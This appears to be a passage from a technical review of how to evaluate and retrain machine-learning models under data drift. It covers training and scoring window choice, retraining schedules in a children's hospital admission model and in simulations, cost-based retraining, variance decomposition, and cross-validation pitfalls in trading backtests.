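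Much the same team later repeated the work on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the earlier paper (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024). When they replaced cross-validation with time-ordered evaluation, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.47 for Drebin and from 0.84 to 0.36 for the neural network. The earlier paper's ranking of the network above Drebin was correct for its two years but did not hold over the longer period. The network was ahead in the second test year but behind in the third and fourth, and over all four years its AUT was 0.49, against 0.50 for Drebin.

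Kan and colleagues also retrained both detectors every month, adding all the new apps with their labels. AUT rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for the network, not far below the cross-validation scores of 0.85 and 0.84. The large falls without retraining therefore combine the effect of leakage with the effect of leaving a detector without updates for years. For an operator who retrains monthly, cross-validation would have overstated performance by much less than those falls.

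That comparison favours retraining because it assumes prompt and correct labels. The monthly updates needed 201,490 labelled apps. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling these four years of apps would take nearly seven years. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the detector's least certain predictions required 1,993 labels and gave AUTs of 0.63 and 0.65.

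The size of the problem also depends on how fast the data change. In a dataset of PDF files, a detector trained on four weeks of data had an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten weeks. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that ten weeks may have been too short for much drift to appear.

### Validation schemes compared under controlled drift

In real data, drift is hard to separate from everything else that changes between two splits, so Schnaubelt simulated series with controlled drift. Each series was autoregressive, meaning that every value depends on the values before it, and the coefficients of that dependence changed slowly over time. Some coefficients followed cycles, while others shifted from one level to another. Schnaubelt applied eight common validation schemes to each series, for several machine learning models, and compared each scheme's estimate of the prediction error with the model's actual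 error on later data.

When the process was stationary, cross-validation gave the most accurate estimates. It tests on every observation and trains on most of the data, whereas forward schemes leave some data unused. As the drift became stronger, cross-validation's errors grew fastest and eventually exceeded those of forward schemes. Even fairly small drift often gave cross-validation the largest bias and variance. Its disadvantage was clearest when the coefficients changed without returning to earlier values. This makes sense because, with cycles, later data resemble some of the earlier data.

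Schnaubelt explains the results as a trade-off. Old data make the error estimate more stable, but they come from a process that no longer exists. Under very strong drift, the second effect was large enough that testing on the last block alone gave the estimates with the lowest variance. An average over many past rounds is therefore not always the best guide to the next one, and someone predicting next quarter's error may have reason to give the latest windows more weight.

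Schnaubelt repeated the comparison with an established trading model on daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015. Random cross-validation again performed worst and forward schemes best, with a difference of about 10% of the estimated error. That is far smaller than the falls in the malware studies, but the predictable part of trading returns is tiny, so a 10% mistake in estimating the error can be larger than one model's advantage over another.

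## How much history to train on and how often to retrain

When the data-generating process drifts, training on old data can make a policy worse, just as testing on old data can make an error estimate less accurate. A longer training window averages out more noise, but the extra data come from further back, when the process was less like today's. The rolling mean is simple enough that we can calculate this tradeoff exactly.

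### The best training window under steady drift

Suppose each outcome is a mean plus independent noise with variance s², and the mean rises by d every period. A forecaster predicts the next outcome with the average of the last m. The newest of these is one period older than the outcome to be predicted and the oldest is m periods older, so their average age is (m + 1)/2. On average, the forecast is therefore too low by d(m + 1)/2. Leaving out the noise in the next outcome, which no forecast can remove, the expected squared error is

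s²/m + (d(m + 1)/2)².

The first term is sampling error, which falls as the window grows. The second is the squared bias from drift, which rises. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m²(m + 1) = 2s²/d²,

so the best length is about (2s²/d²)^(1/3). For s = 1 and d = 0.01 this is the cube root of 20,000, or about 27 observations.

| Window m | Sampling error | Squared bias | Total |
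|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.255 | 0.265 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 1.010 | 1.015 |

Lengthening the window from 50 to 200 observations improved the forecast when the mean was constant, but with the steady drift here it makes the error about twelve times as large. An expanding window is even worse, because its error grows without limit as the record gets longer.

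The best window length does not depend very strongly on the rate of drift. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long, so even a rough estimate of d narrows the choice considerably. The formula is exact only for a mean. A neural network has many more parameters to estimate, so it generally needs a longer window at the same rate of drift.

After a sudden break, training only on data since the break works best if the break is large, but including older data can be more accurate if it is small. Suppose the mean jumped 20 observations ago and s = 1. Using only the 20 newest observations gives an error of 1/20 = 0.05. Using the last 1,000 gives an error of 0.96 if the jump was 1, but only 0.011 if it was 0.1.

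For sequential decisions, *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to use the data to choose where the training window should start. The method tests whether the long-run value of each action in each state has stayed constant, looks for the latest change, and trains the policy on the data since then. It was applied to a study of medical interns who received phone messages encouraging them to be active. Such messages can become ineffective or even counterproductive as people get used to them. In simulations and in the intern data, policies trained this way did about as well as those from competing methods, and often better.

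### Weighting observations by age

A window gives every observation inside it the same weight and everything older no weight at all. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, allow any set of weights. Their observations are whole market paths, each long enough to hedge one option. Let wₖ be the weight on the path that is k periods old, with all weights adding up to 1. Two quantities then describe the trade-off:

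N_eff = 1/Σwₖ²  and  D_p = (Σwₖkᵖ)^(1/p).

N_eff is the effective sample size, and D_p is a weighted measure of the data's age. With equal weights on the last m observations, N_eff is m and D₁ is (m + 1)/2. The error of the rolling mean is then s²/N_eff + (dD₁)². This formula also holds for unequal weights.

Schneider and colleagues' main assumption is that the market changes by at most ρ per period, meaning that one can turn one period's distribution of paths into the next by moving no path further than ρ. They also assume that the paths are independent. With probability at least 1 − β, the distribution in the next period then lies within a distance

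ρD_p + (c₂N_eff^(−ν) + √(log(1/β)/(c₁N_eff)))^(1/p)

of the weighted historical one. The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. If a policy's expected loss is acceptable for every distribution within that distance, it will be acceptable in the next period too, with the same probability.

The first term grows with the age of the data and the second shrinks with the effective sample size, as with the rolling mean. But the theorem does not give a window length, because it establishes only that suitable constants c₁, c₂ and ν exist. The user also has to supply ρ, usually from past changes, and the next change may be larger. The theorem requires p > 1, which gives the oldest data more influence on the bound. For 27 equal weights, D is 14 at p = 1 and 16 at p = 2.

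The best weights in this framework fall with age and eventually reach zero. For the rolling mean, they fall in a straight line. Linearly declining weights over 36 observations have an effective sample size of 27.4, about the same as an equal-weight window of 27, but their average age is 12.7 periods instead of 14, and the error falls from 0.057 to 0.053. Another common choice, multiplying the weight by a constant factor for each extra period of age, gives no improvement here because the average age is exactly the same as for an equal-weight window with the same effective sample size. Gains from better weights can therefore be small compared with gains from a better window length. In Schneider and colleagues' simulated markets, age weighting cut tail losses by only about 3% under ordinary training.

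### A separate window for scoring

An operator who has trained several candidates must also decide how much past data to compare them on. This scoring window need not match the training window. A model may need three years of data to train, while only the last three months show how well it works now.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose the scoring window from the data. For a fixed model, let Aₖ be its average loss over the last k periods, and let uₖ be an allowance for sampling error, computed from the variance of the losses. A longer window has a smaller allowance but may be biased by old data. Han and colleagues estimate this bias by comparing each window with all the shorter ones:

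bₖ = the largest value of |Aₖ − Aᵢ| − uₖ − uᵢ over all i ≤ k, or zero if that is negative.

If two averages differ by more than sampling error can explain, the older data probably come from different conditions. The method picks the k with the smallest bₖ + uₖ.

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.30 over the last 4 weeks, 0.27 over 12 weeks and 0.18 over 52 weeks, with allowances of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.015. The 12-week average differs from the 4-week one by 0.03, which is within their combined allowance of 0.08, so its estimated bias is zero and its total of bias plus allowance is 0.03. The 52-week average differs from the 4-week one by 0.12, which exceeds their combined allowance by 0.055, so its total is 0.07. The 4-week window has a total of 0.05. The method therefore chooses 12 weeks, which has the smallest total.

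Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best window's error, even when the rate of drift is unknown. The proof requires independent observations and bounded losses. If the model's expected loss changes by at most Δ per period, the best scoring window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), the same power as for the training window. But the two windows can have very different lengths because Δ measures the change in one model's loss, while d measures the change in the data.

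Han and colleagues compare two models by applying the method to the difference between the two models' losses. If a turbulent month raises both losses by the same amount, the difference does not change. A window that is too long for estimating either model's current loss can therefore still be suitable for choosing between them. With more than two candidates, the method runs a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons.

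Han and colleagues compared the adaptive window with fixed scoring windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods. The best fixed window was 64 weeks for estimating the share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, where change was slow, but only 4 months for predicting apartment prices in Dubai, where change was more abrupt. Across six settings, four of which were simulated, the adaptive window had the lowest error in only one. However, its error was never more than about 1.5 times that of the best method, while every fixed window had at least 2.6 times the best method's error in some setting. The adaptive window is therefore mainly useful to someone who does not know how fast conditions are changing. The proof does not strictly cover these experiments because they used simplified allowances.

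The method also cannot use older data from a regime that has returned. Han and colleagues mention seasons and trends as future work.

### Reporting only the best window

Researchers who compare forecasts have used very different training windows. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists published studies of monthly exchange rates with windows of 93, 120 and 216 months. Readers usually see results for only one length and can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

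Trying many window lengths and reporting only the most favorable result is data snooping, a form of multiple testing. It makes an ordinary test reject a true hypothesis more often than its stated error rate. Rossi and Inoue simulated records of 200 observations in which the hypothesis of no difference was true. When they searched all windows from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most significant result, three standard tests at the 5% level rejected that hypothesis 17.5% to 25.3% of the time. Trying just five windows gave rates of 13% to 14.5%. The error rate also remained too high in their large-sample calculations, so more data does not solve the problem.

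Rossi and Inoue solve this by computing the test statistic for every window length in a range fixed in advance, normally from 15% to 85% of the record. One version of the test uses the largest absolute value and another uses the average. Each has its own critical value, which accounts for trying many window lengths. In a two-sided comparison of two models at the 5% level, the largest absolute value must exceed 2.75, compared with 1.96 for a single window length chosen in advance.

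Testing a range of windows also reduces the risk of missing an effect that shows up with only some of them. In one simulation, an extra predictor helped for only the first 80 of 200 observations. A test with a 160-observation window detected this 23% of the time, the average test 65% and the largest-value test 94%. But in a comparison of two models where neither contained the other, with a break at the same date, the largest-value test detected the difference only 8% of the time, compared with 38% for a 10-observation window.

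The two versions can lead to different conclusions. Rossi and Inoue tested whether interest-rate differences predict exchange rates better than a forecast of no change. With a 120-month window, they found a significant improvement for two of eight currencies. They found significant improvements for six currencies with the largest-value test, but for only one with the average test. The improvements tended to appear at short windows, which suggests that the relation was unstable. The largest-value result is evidence that some window would have worked, but it does not show that anyone could have picked that window beforehand. To find out, an operator has to test a rule for choosing the window as part of the retraining procedure.

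These tests follow West in treating the window as a fixed share of the record as the record grows. Giacomini and White's hypothesis can typically be true for only one window length, just as the rolling mean tied with a forecast of zero only at m = 100, so Rossi and Inoue test it differently. They use the smallest absolute statistic in the range of windows, and reject only if the difference is significant at every window. At the 5% level, this test rejected a true hypothesis 8% to 11% of the time with 100 forecasts and 4% to 6% with 500.

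### What waiting costs

Choosing the retraining interval involves the same trade-off, because a policy's training data age while the policy is in use. Suppose the forecaster recomputes the rolling mean only every h periods. A mean that has been in use for a periods, where a runs from 0 to h − 1, has bias d(a + (m + 1)/2).

With s = 1, d = 0.01 and m = 27, recomputing every 30 periods instead of every period raises the average error from 0.057 to 0.126. Shortening the window to about 20 observations, the best length for that interval, reduces the error only to 0.120. If the drift is a tenth as fast and the window is the best one for that rate, waiting 30 periods raises the error by only 18%. The retraining interval should therefore depend on how fast the process changes, and it should be chosen together with the window.

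Real models do not always get worse so smoothly. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues paired four standard model types with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs, they trained the model on one year of data ending at a random date, then tested it after a random delay without retraining. Performance degraded in 91% of the pairs.

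Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed quite suddenly. A neural network failed this way on a dataset where ridge regression remained accurate. In other cases, the median error stayed fairly steady but the gap between its 25th and 75th percentiles widened, so the model became less reliable.

Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes, so the failures were not just the result of obvious breaks in the data. But they kept only pairs of model and dataset in which the model initially predicted well, and they looked at just four fields, so the 91% is not an estimate of how often deployed models in general degrade. The study also compared models of different ages, not different retraining schedules.

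### Ten schedules at a children's hospital

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, compared retraining schedules. They used 409,307 visits to the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital from July 2018 to June 2024, about 20% of which ended in admission. When a child arrives, their model estimates the chance of admission from information such as age, urgency, previous visits and the triage nurse's notes. It combines the predictions of up to four simpler models. They used the first year for training and validation, then simulated the next five years with each of nine retraining intervals and with a static model that they never retrained.

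The two main measures are the AUROC and the daily bed error. The AUROC, another name for the AUC, measures here how reliably the model ranks admitted children above those who went home. The daily bed error is the difference between the sum of the day's predicted probabilities and the actual number of admissions. If three children have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the model predicts a need for 1.2 beds, and if two are admitted the error is 0.8. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day on average. The table summarises results calculated week by week.

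| Retraining interval | AUROC (mean) | Bed error (mean) | Bed error (median) | Bed error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.843 | 2.57 | 2.14 | 1.79 |
| 2 weeks | 0.843 | 2.61 | 2.17 | 1.81 |
| 1 month | 0.844 | 2.73 | 2.15 | 1.96 |
| 2 months | 0.841 | 2.88 | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| 3 months | 0.842 | 3.69 | 2.48 | 4.64 |
| 6 months | 0.840 | 3.53 | 2.55 | 2.98 |
| 1 year | 0.837 | 4.08 | 2.96 | 3.37 |
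| 2 years | 0.831 | 3.94 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| 3 years | 0.843 | 5.86 | 4.50 | 3.94 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 | 8.06 | 5.27 |

Weekly and two-monthly retraining had almost the same median bed error, but the two-monthly mean was 12% higher because of the weeks with large errors. With three-monthly retraining, the median was still only 2.48, but the standard deviation was more than two and a half times that of weekly retraining. Someone who looked only at medians would miss most of this, and a hospital has most reason to worry about the weeks when the forecast is far too low.

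The choice of measure matters even more for the three-year interval, which has the same AUROC as weekly retraining but more than twice the bed error. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the children. If every child's chance of admission rises by three percentage points and the model doesn't account for this, the ranking stays the same, but with 187 visits a day the forecast is about 5.6 beds too low. Between 2019 and 2024, the static model's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 and its bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6, mainly because it also predicted too few admissions after 2022. Over the same years, the bed error under weekly retraining fell from 2.5 to 1.8.

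The static model deteriorated most after January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's first large wave of COVID-19. A classifier distinguished visits in 2022–2024 from those in the first training year with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the two groups were very different. Even with weekly retraining, the bed error reached 5.0 in the third quarter of 2021, when the number of visits varied most.

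The error does not rise steadily with the retraining interval. Mean error is larger when retraining every year than every two years, and larger when retraining every three months than every six. One likely reason is chance in when the retraining dates fall. With a three-year interval, a five-year test includes only one retraining, so the result depends heavily on whether it falls just before or just after a major change. Repeating each schedule with several starting dates would show how much the timing matters.

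Williams and colleagues describe fortnightly and monthly retraining as "non-inferior" to weekly retraining. They compared weekly bed errors with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and found no significant difference (p = 0.52 and p = 0.34). Monthly retraining may well be good enough, but a non-significant difference does not establish non-inferiority. That requires setting in advance the largest acceptable deterioration, for instance 0.25 beds a day, and then showing that the confidence interval for the difference excludes anything worse. Williams and colleagues set no such margin. The signed-rank test also uses the ranks of the differences instead of their full size, so it gives limited weight to a few very bad weeks, and longer gaps between retraining did most of their damage in those weeks.

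### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

A model can be retrained on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or when its performance appears to be getting worse. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, using artificial data, network traffic records that may contain attacks, and loans that may default. The model was a simple linear classifier. Dasari artificially added sudden, gradual or recurring changes, even to the real datasets.

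One retraining rule followed a fixed schedule. Another retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold. A third used ADWIN, an algorithm that tests for a statistically significant difference in error between older and newer data. Each rule allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. While a new version was being trained and deployed, the old one stayed in use and no further retraining could start.

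The table gives accuracy after the change on artificial data, for models that did not learn between retrainings.

| Retraining rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The fixed schedule did best after sudden and gradual changes. The error threshold did best when the process switched back and forth, perhaps because it could respond soon after each switch, but its lead over the fixed schedule was not statistically significant.

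The two alarms failed for different reasons. The error threshold often reacted to noise and used up its retraining budget too early. With short delays it retrained 11.7 times on average before the change and never afterwards. ADWIN triggered too rarely, especially when errors rose slowly, and used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. Dasari had tuned both alarms beforehand, but a threshold that gave few false alarms on one simulated record could give many on another.

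At the largest budget, the schedule called for retraining every 500 observations, but in the slow setting each new version took 520 observations to train and deploy, so every second retraining was skipped and the real budget was half the nominal one. Unexpectedly, longer delays helped the error threshold. After a sudden change, its accuracy rose from 0.493 with short delays to 0.717 with long ones, because the long delays blocked many of the early false alarms. That is close to the schedule's average accuracy, so much of the threshold's disadvantage came from how it used its budget. A schedule with a few extra retrainings reserved for alarms might do better than either method alone, but Dasari did not test this.

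The choice of retraining rule mattered much less when the model also made a small update after every observation. Dasari counted a difference as practically significant if it exceeded two percentage points and was large relative to its variation. Of 54 comparisons between retraining rules, 44 met this standard without the incremental updates and none did with them. With the updates, never retraining was as good as any other rule. On artificial data, the incrementally updated model had an accuracy of 0.774 without any full retraining, compared with 0.658 for the best rule without updates. On loan data the gain was much smaller, from 0.704 to 0.715. Scheduled retraining slightly reduced the updated loan model's accuracy, to 0.702, because each retraining used a short stretch of recent data and discarded what the model had learned earlier.

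These results apply to a linear model when outcomes are available immediately. Dasari did not test delayed outcomes, but a lender may wait months or years to learn whether a loan will default. A large neural network may also respond differently to continual small updates. Dasari left out three of five candidate datasets, one of them because its inputs changed substantially over time without a consistent loss of accuracy. The runs therefore compare retraining rules only when a change in the data is known to reduce accuracy.

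With incremental updates, the policy changes during the test window, so a rolling evaluation has to score the policy on each observation before using that observation for an update.

### Putting a price on retraining

Accuracy alone cannot determine the best interval, because retraining costs money and staff time. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, combine these costs in one formula. Let ℓ(i, t) be the expected loss in period t of a model trained in period i, and let r(t) be the date of the most recent training. Over T periods with R retrainings, the total cost is proportional to

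αR + Σ ℓ(r(t), t),

where α is the cost of one retraining relative to the cost of error. For a classifier, α = 0.9 means that retraining once costs as much as getting 90% of one period's predictions wrong.

Regol and colleagues show that if training one period later changes the loss by at most L, the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. For T = 10, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, this is 0.5, so it is best not to retrain at all. A direct calculation gives the same result. Retraining in period s reduces the loss by at most sL in each of the remaining 11 − s periods, or at most 30L = 0.3 in total, well below the retraining cost of α = 0.9. The bound can be loose. At α = 0.4 it allows three retrainings, even though each would still reduce the total loss by at most 0.3, which is less than α.

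Future losses are unknown in practice, so Regol and colleagues forecast them with a simple regression on the training date, the test date, the gap between them and a measure of how much the data have shifted. Their method retrains if the 95th percentile of the forecast total cost is lower with retraining than without. It had a lower cost than three drift detectors and an earlier cost-based method on six of seven classification datasets.

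On electricity-price data, the best schedule with perfect foresight never retrained at α = 0.9 and retrained 5.6 times on average at α = 0.1. Regol and colleagues' method retrained an average of 0.1 and 2.5 times, respectively. ADWIN at its stricter setting retrained once on average in both cases, because drift detectors don't factor in cost. Regol and colleagues' forecasts need a record of how past versions performed as they aged, which a rolling evaluation with overlapping test windows can provide.

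A full retraining took about five minutes on the Perth hospital's computers, so retraining weekly instead of monthly would add little more than three hours of computing a year. Most of the extra work would be checking and deploying 40 more versions. Monthly retraining had a mean error 0.155 beds higher than weekly retraining, or about 57 beds over a year of daily forecasts. If that difference is real, each additional retraining avoids about 1.4 beds of forecast error, and the hospital would have to decide whether that is worth the staff time.

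## What the outcomes are a distribution of

The standard deviations in the Perth study measure how much the bed error varied from week to week under one retraining schedule, while Zernikov's variances measure how much results differed between hedged options. Because the spread comes from different sources, the two measures are useful for different questions. Evaluations of retrained policies have five common sources of spread.

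| What varies | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes within a test window | The trained version and the period | How much do results differ while one version is in use? |
| Test windows | The retraining procedure | How does the procedure perform as conditions change? |
| Seeds | The training and test data | How much does the result depend on chance in training? |
| Assets | The procedure and the dates | Does the procedure work in other markets? |
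| Simulated paths | The model that generates the paths | What could happen if that model were right? |

### Spread within and between test windows

Let Y be the outcome of an episode and W the test window it comes from. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | W)] + Var(E[Y | W]).

The total variance is the average variance within a window plus the variance of the window means. Suppose a policy earns an average of 10 per episode in calm windows and −5 in crises, and the two kinds of window are equally likely. If results within each window have a standard deviation of 5, the variance within windows is 25 and the variance between them is 7.5² = 56.25, for a total of 81.25.

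Adding episodes to each window reduces the uncertainty from only one of these parts. Call the within-window variance V and the between-window variance B. With K independent windows, each containing n independent episodes, the variance of the overall average is

B/K + V/(nK).

Ten windows of 100 episodes each give a standard error of about 2.4. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would give 0.29, roughly an eighth of the correct figure. Even with 1,000 episodes in each window, the standard error would still be about 2.4.

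Hedging episodes also depend on each other because options hedged over the same 21 days share one path of the index. Zernikov chose test episodes so that any two cover either the same 21 days or entirely separate ones. A trading year has room for at most twelve such periods, so a test year with hundreds of episodes contains at most twelve separate index paths.

### Pooled results depend on the mix

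Putting all the episodes into one histogram produces a mixture. If Fₖ(x) is the share of outcomes in window k that are at most x, the pooled distribution is

F(x) = Σ wₖFₖ(x),

where wₖ is window k's share of all the episodes. If more options trade in later years, those years count for more. Giving every year equal weight describes a typical year, while counting every episode equally describes a typical option. The weights matter even more in the tail. If one window in twenty is a crisis, that window alone may supply the worst 5% of all outcomes. Their average then describes one bad period, although a reader could easily take it for a risk that is always present.

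Unequal weights can even reverse a comparison. In this example policy A is better than policy B in both regimes:

| Policy | Mean in calm periods | Mean in crises | Share of episodes in crises | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −5 | 80% | −2 |
| B | 9 | −6 | 20% | 6 |

A's pooled mean is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2, and B's is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−6) = 6. B appears ahead by 8 only because most of its episodes come from calm periods. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

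Scoring both policies on the same episodes prevents it. If a share q of those episodes falls in crises, A's mean is 10 − 15q and B's is 9 − 15q, so A is ahead by 1 whatever the mix. The difference is also easier to estimate because the large swings between calm and crisis cancel out. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026), a benchmark that measures how leaks of future information inflate trading results, uses this paired design. Its clean run and every leaky variant have the same yearly splits from 2016 to 2024 and the same model settings. Even with pairing, the winner would depend on q if A were better than B in calm periods and worse in crises.

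Policies are harder to pair when they choose their own episodes. If an episode is one trade, and A trades mostly in crises while B trades mostly in calm markets, they have no common set of trades. An analyst can instead compare their profits over the same calendar days, counting a day without a position as zero. This comparison also reflects how well each policy chooses when to trade, which average profit per trade leaves out.

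### Three years of trading PepsiCo against Coca-Cola

Graziano (2026), in *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, tested a policy that bets that the gap between PepsiCo's and Coca-Cola's share prices will return to its usual size. The policy opens a position when the gap is a set number of standard deviations from normal and closes it when that deviation falls below a second threshold. In each round of the rolling evaluation, Graziano chose both thresholds using two years of data and tested them on the next year, starting with $100,000.

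| Test year | Opening threshold | Trades | Profit | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.30 | 12 | $13,794 | 2.14 |
| 2021 | 2.15 | 1 | −$391 | −0.07 |
| 2022 | 2.00 | 1 | −$2,796 | −0.50 |

Graziano then joined the three series of daily returns and calculated a single Sharpe ratio of 0.64 from all the days, including the many without a position. The average of the yearly ratios is lower, at 0.52.

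The 0.64 is the Sharpe ratio for someone who began using the procedure in January 2020 and retrained it every year until the end of 2022. None of the three years came close to that figure, so it does not describe a typical year. Someone who started a year later would have had only losses. The 0.64 is also a very imprecise estimate of the procedure's long-run Sharpe ratio, because three years of daily returns give a standard error of about 0.58 even if the market's behaviour never changes. Counting trades makes the sample look larger than it is, because 12 of the 14 fell in the same year.

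The three results also come from three different versions. The version used in 2020 had the lowest opening threshold and so would trade more readily, but 2020 was also the year of the COVID-19 crash. The table doesn't show which of these explains the 2020 result. Running the 2020 version in 2021 and 2022 as well would help by showing how the same thresholds did in calmer markets.

Another of Graziano's checks suggests that the outcomes depended heavily on the market. With thresholds chosen on all of 2018–2023, the policy made nine trades and earned $16,941 over the same period. Leaving out February to April 2020 reduced this to eight trades and $5,759, and the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.28. From 2023 onward, the policy with these thresholds made one trade and lost $28,131.

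### Why 22 windows and nine seeds are not 198 tests

Belyakov trained nine versions of the share-trading policy for each of 22 test windows, each with a different seed. For each stock index, Belyakov reports the mean and standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio over "198 samples". But the nine versions for any one window are tested on the same six months of the market, so a good or bad period affects all nine results.

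Suppose that the Sharpe ratio varies between windows with a standard deviation of 1, and that the seed adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1/22 + 0.25/198 = 0.047. About 27 independent results with the same total spread would give the same precision, and an unlimited number of seeds would raise that figure only to 27.5. More seeds do give a better estimate of how much the policy depends on chance in training, but only more test windows can show how it performs under other conditions. The 22 windows are not fully independent either, because consecutive versions of the policy share most of their training data.

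The standard deviations Belyakov reports for the seven indices, 0.19 to 0.48, are puzzling. If daily returns are roughly independent, chance alone gives six-month Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 1.4. The reported figures are too small to be the spread of half-year results and are closer to the standard error of their average, which would be about 1.4/√22 = 0.30. The difference changes the risk of using the policy. For the S&P 500, where the mean is 1.61, a half-year with a negative Sharpe ratio would almost never occur if the standard deviation were 0.48, but would occur about one time in eight if it were 1.4.

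Results from several markets have a similar problem. Belyakov's Sharpe ratios across seven indices have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Three of the seven are American indices with many companies in common, and all seven went through the crash of 2020. The results are useful evidence that the method is not tuned to one exchange, but they are weaker evidence than results from seven independent markets would be.

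### One history or many paths

A rolling evaluation joins its test windows into one record. López de Prado (2017), in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, accepts that this record has a clear historical meaning and, with proper purging, no leakage, but objects that it tests a single scenario, which researchers can easily overfit by trying many strategies. The result also depends on the order in which events happened, and the earliest decisions rest on little data.

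His alternative is combinatorial purged cross-validation. It divides the record into N consecutive groups and tests on every possible selection of k groups, each time training on the rest after purging. The number of splits is

C(N, k) = N!/(k!(N − k)!).

Each group appears in a share k/N of the splits, so it receives (k/N) × C(N, k) test results from differently trained versions. Taking one result from each group gives a complete path through the record. With N = 6 and k = 2, there are 15 splits and 5 paths. López de Prado assembles the first path like this:

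| Group tested | Groups used for training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Calculating a Sharpe ratio for each path gives a distribution instead of a single number. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used ten groups and tested on eight at a time. This gave 45 splits and 36 paths, but left only two groups for training each version.

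Every path contains the same market events in the same order, although López de Prado describes the paths as simulating many scenarios. Only the trained versions of the policy differ. Buying and holding an index involves no training, so all its paths would be identical, with zero spread, however risky the index. The spread over paths therefore measures how sensitive the results are to the choice of training data, not how the policy would fare in a crisis that the record does not contain.

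### Training on data from after the test

The main objection to the method is that it trains on data from after the period being tested. With six groups and two tested at a time, 24 of the 30 group results come from versions trained partly on later data, and every path includes at least four of these results. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022), which used ordinary purged cross-validation for some of its analyses, notes the same disadvantage.

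Li proves that if every training set covers at least a share α of the record, the test sets together cover a share β, and α + β exceeds 1, then some version must train on data from after its test, however the sets are arranged. In the example, α is 2/3 and β is 1. Li argues that under drift such a test shows whether a type of model could have fitted a past period, while an investor wants to know whether it could have made money at the time.

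López de Prado replies that if training on the future made results too optimistic, tests run backward through time would systematically beat tests run forward, and he reports that they don't. However, steady drift would produce no such difference. For the mean that rises by 0.01 per period, a rolling window of the 200 observations before the test date has an expected squared error of 1.015. Training on the 200 observations after the test date gives the same error, because the bias is equally large in the other direction. Training on 100 before and 100 after gives an error of only 0.005, because the two biases cancel.

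So the backward test looks no better than the forward one, while the two-sided test understates the error in actual use by a factor of about 200. Purging the same number of observations on each side would not change this. Choosing the training window with a two-sided test would also lead to ever longer windows, although a window of about 27 observations is best for someone who has only past data. The cancellation is exact only for a steady trend with equal amounts of data on both sides, but it shows how two-sided testing can hide the error that drift causes.

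### Evidence from synthetic markets

When the process is stationary, the evidence favours cross-validation. In Li's simulation with unpredictable returns, the true correlation between predictions and outcomes was zero. Purged five-fold cross-validation gave an estimate of 0.000 (standard error 0.012), an expanding walk-forward test gave 0.017 (0.015), and a single test on the last fifth of the data gave 0.044 (0.028). None of these estimates is clearly different from zero, but cross-validation was the most precise because it tested on the whole record.

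*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison that found the combinatorial method superior at limiting overfitting, although walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulation. The comparison, by Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco, used synthetic markets and measured, among other things, the probability of backtest overfitting. This measure, from *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017), is the probability that the configuration that performs best on the selection data does worse than the median configuration on the test data.

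That measure is about choosing between strategies, and a method can be good at this without accurately forecasting live performance. A synthetic market that switches between regimes with fixed probabilities is also stationary, so success in it does not answer the objection about drift. The measure is usually estimated with a related combinatorial method, and *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticizes the inventors of that method for paying too little attention to the high correlation between its test sets.

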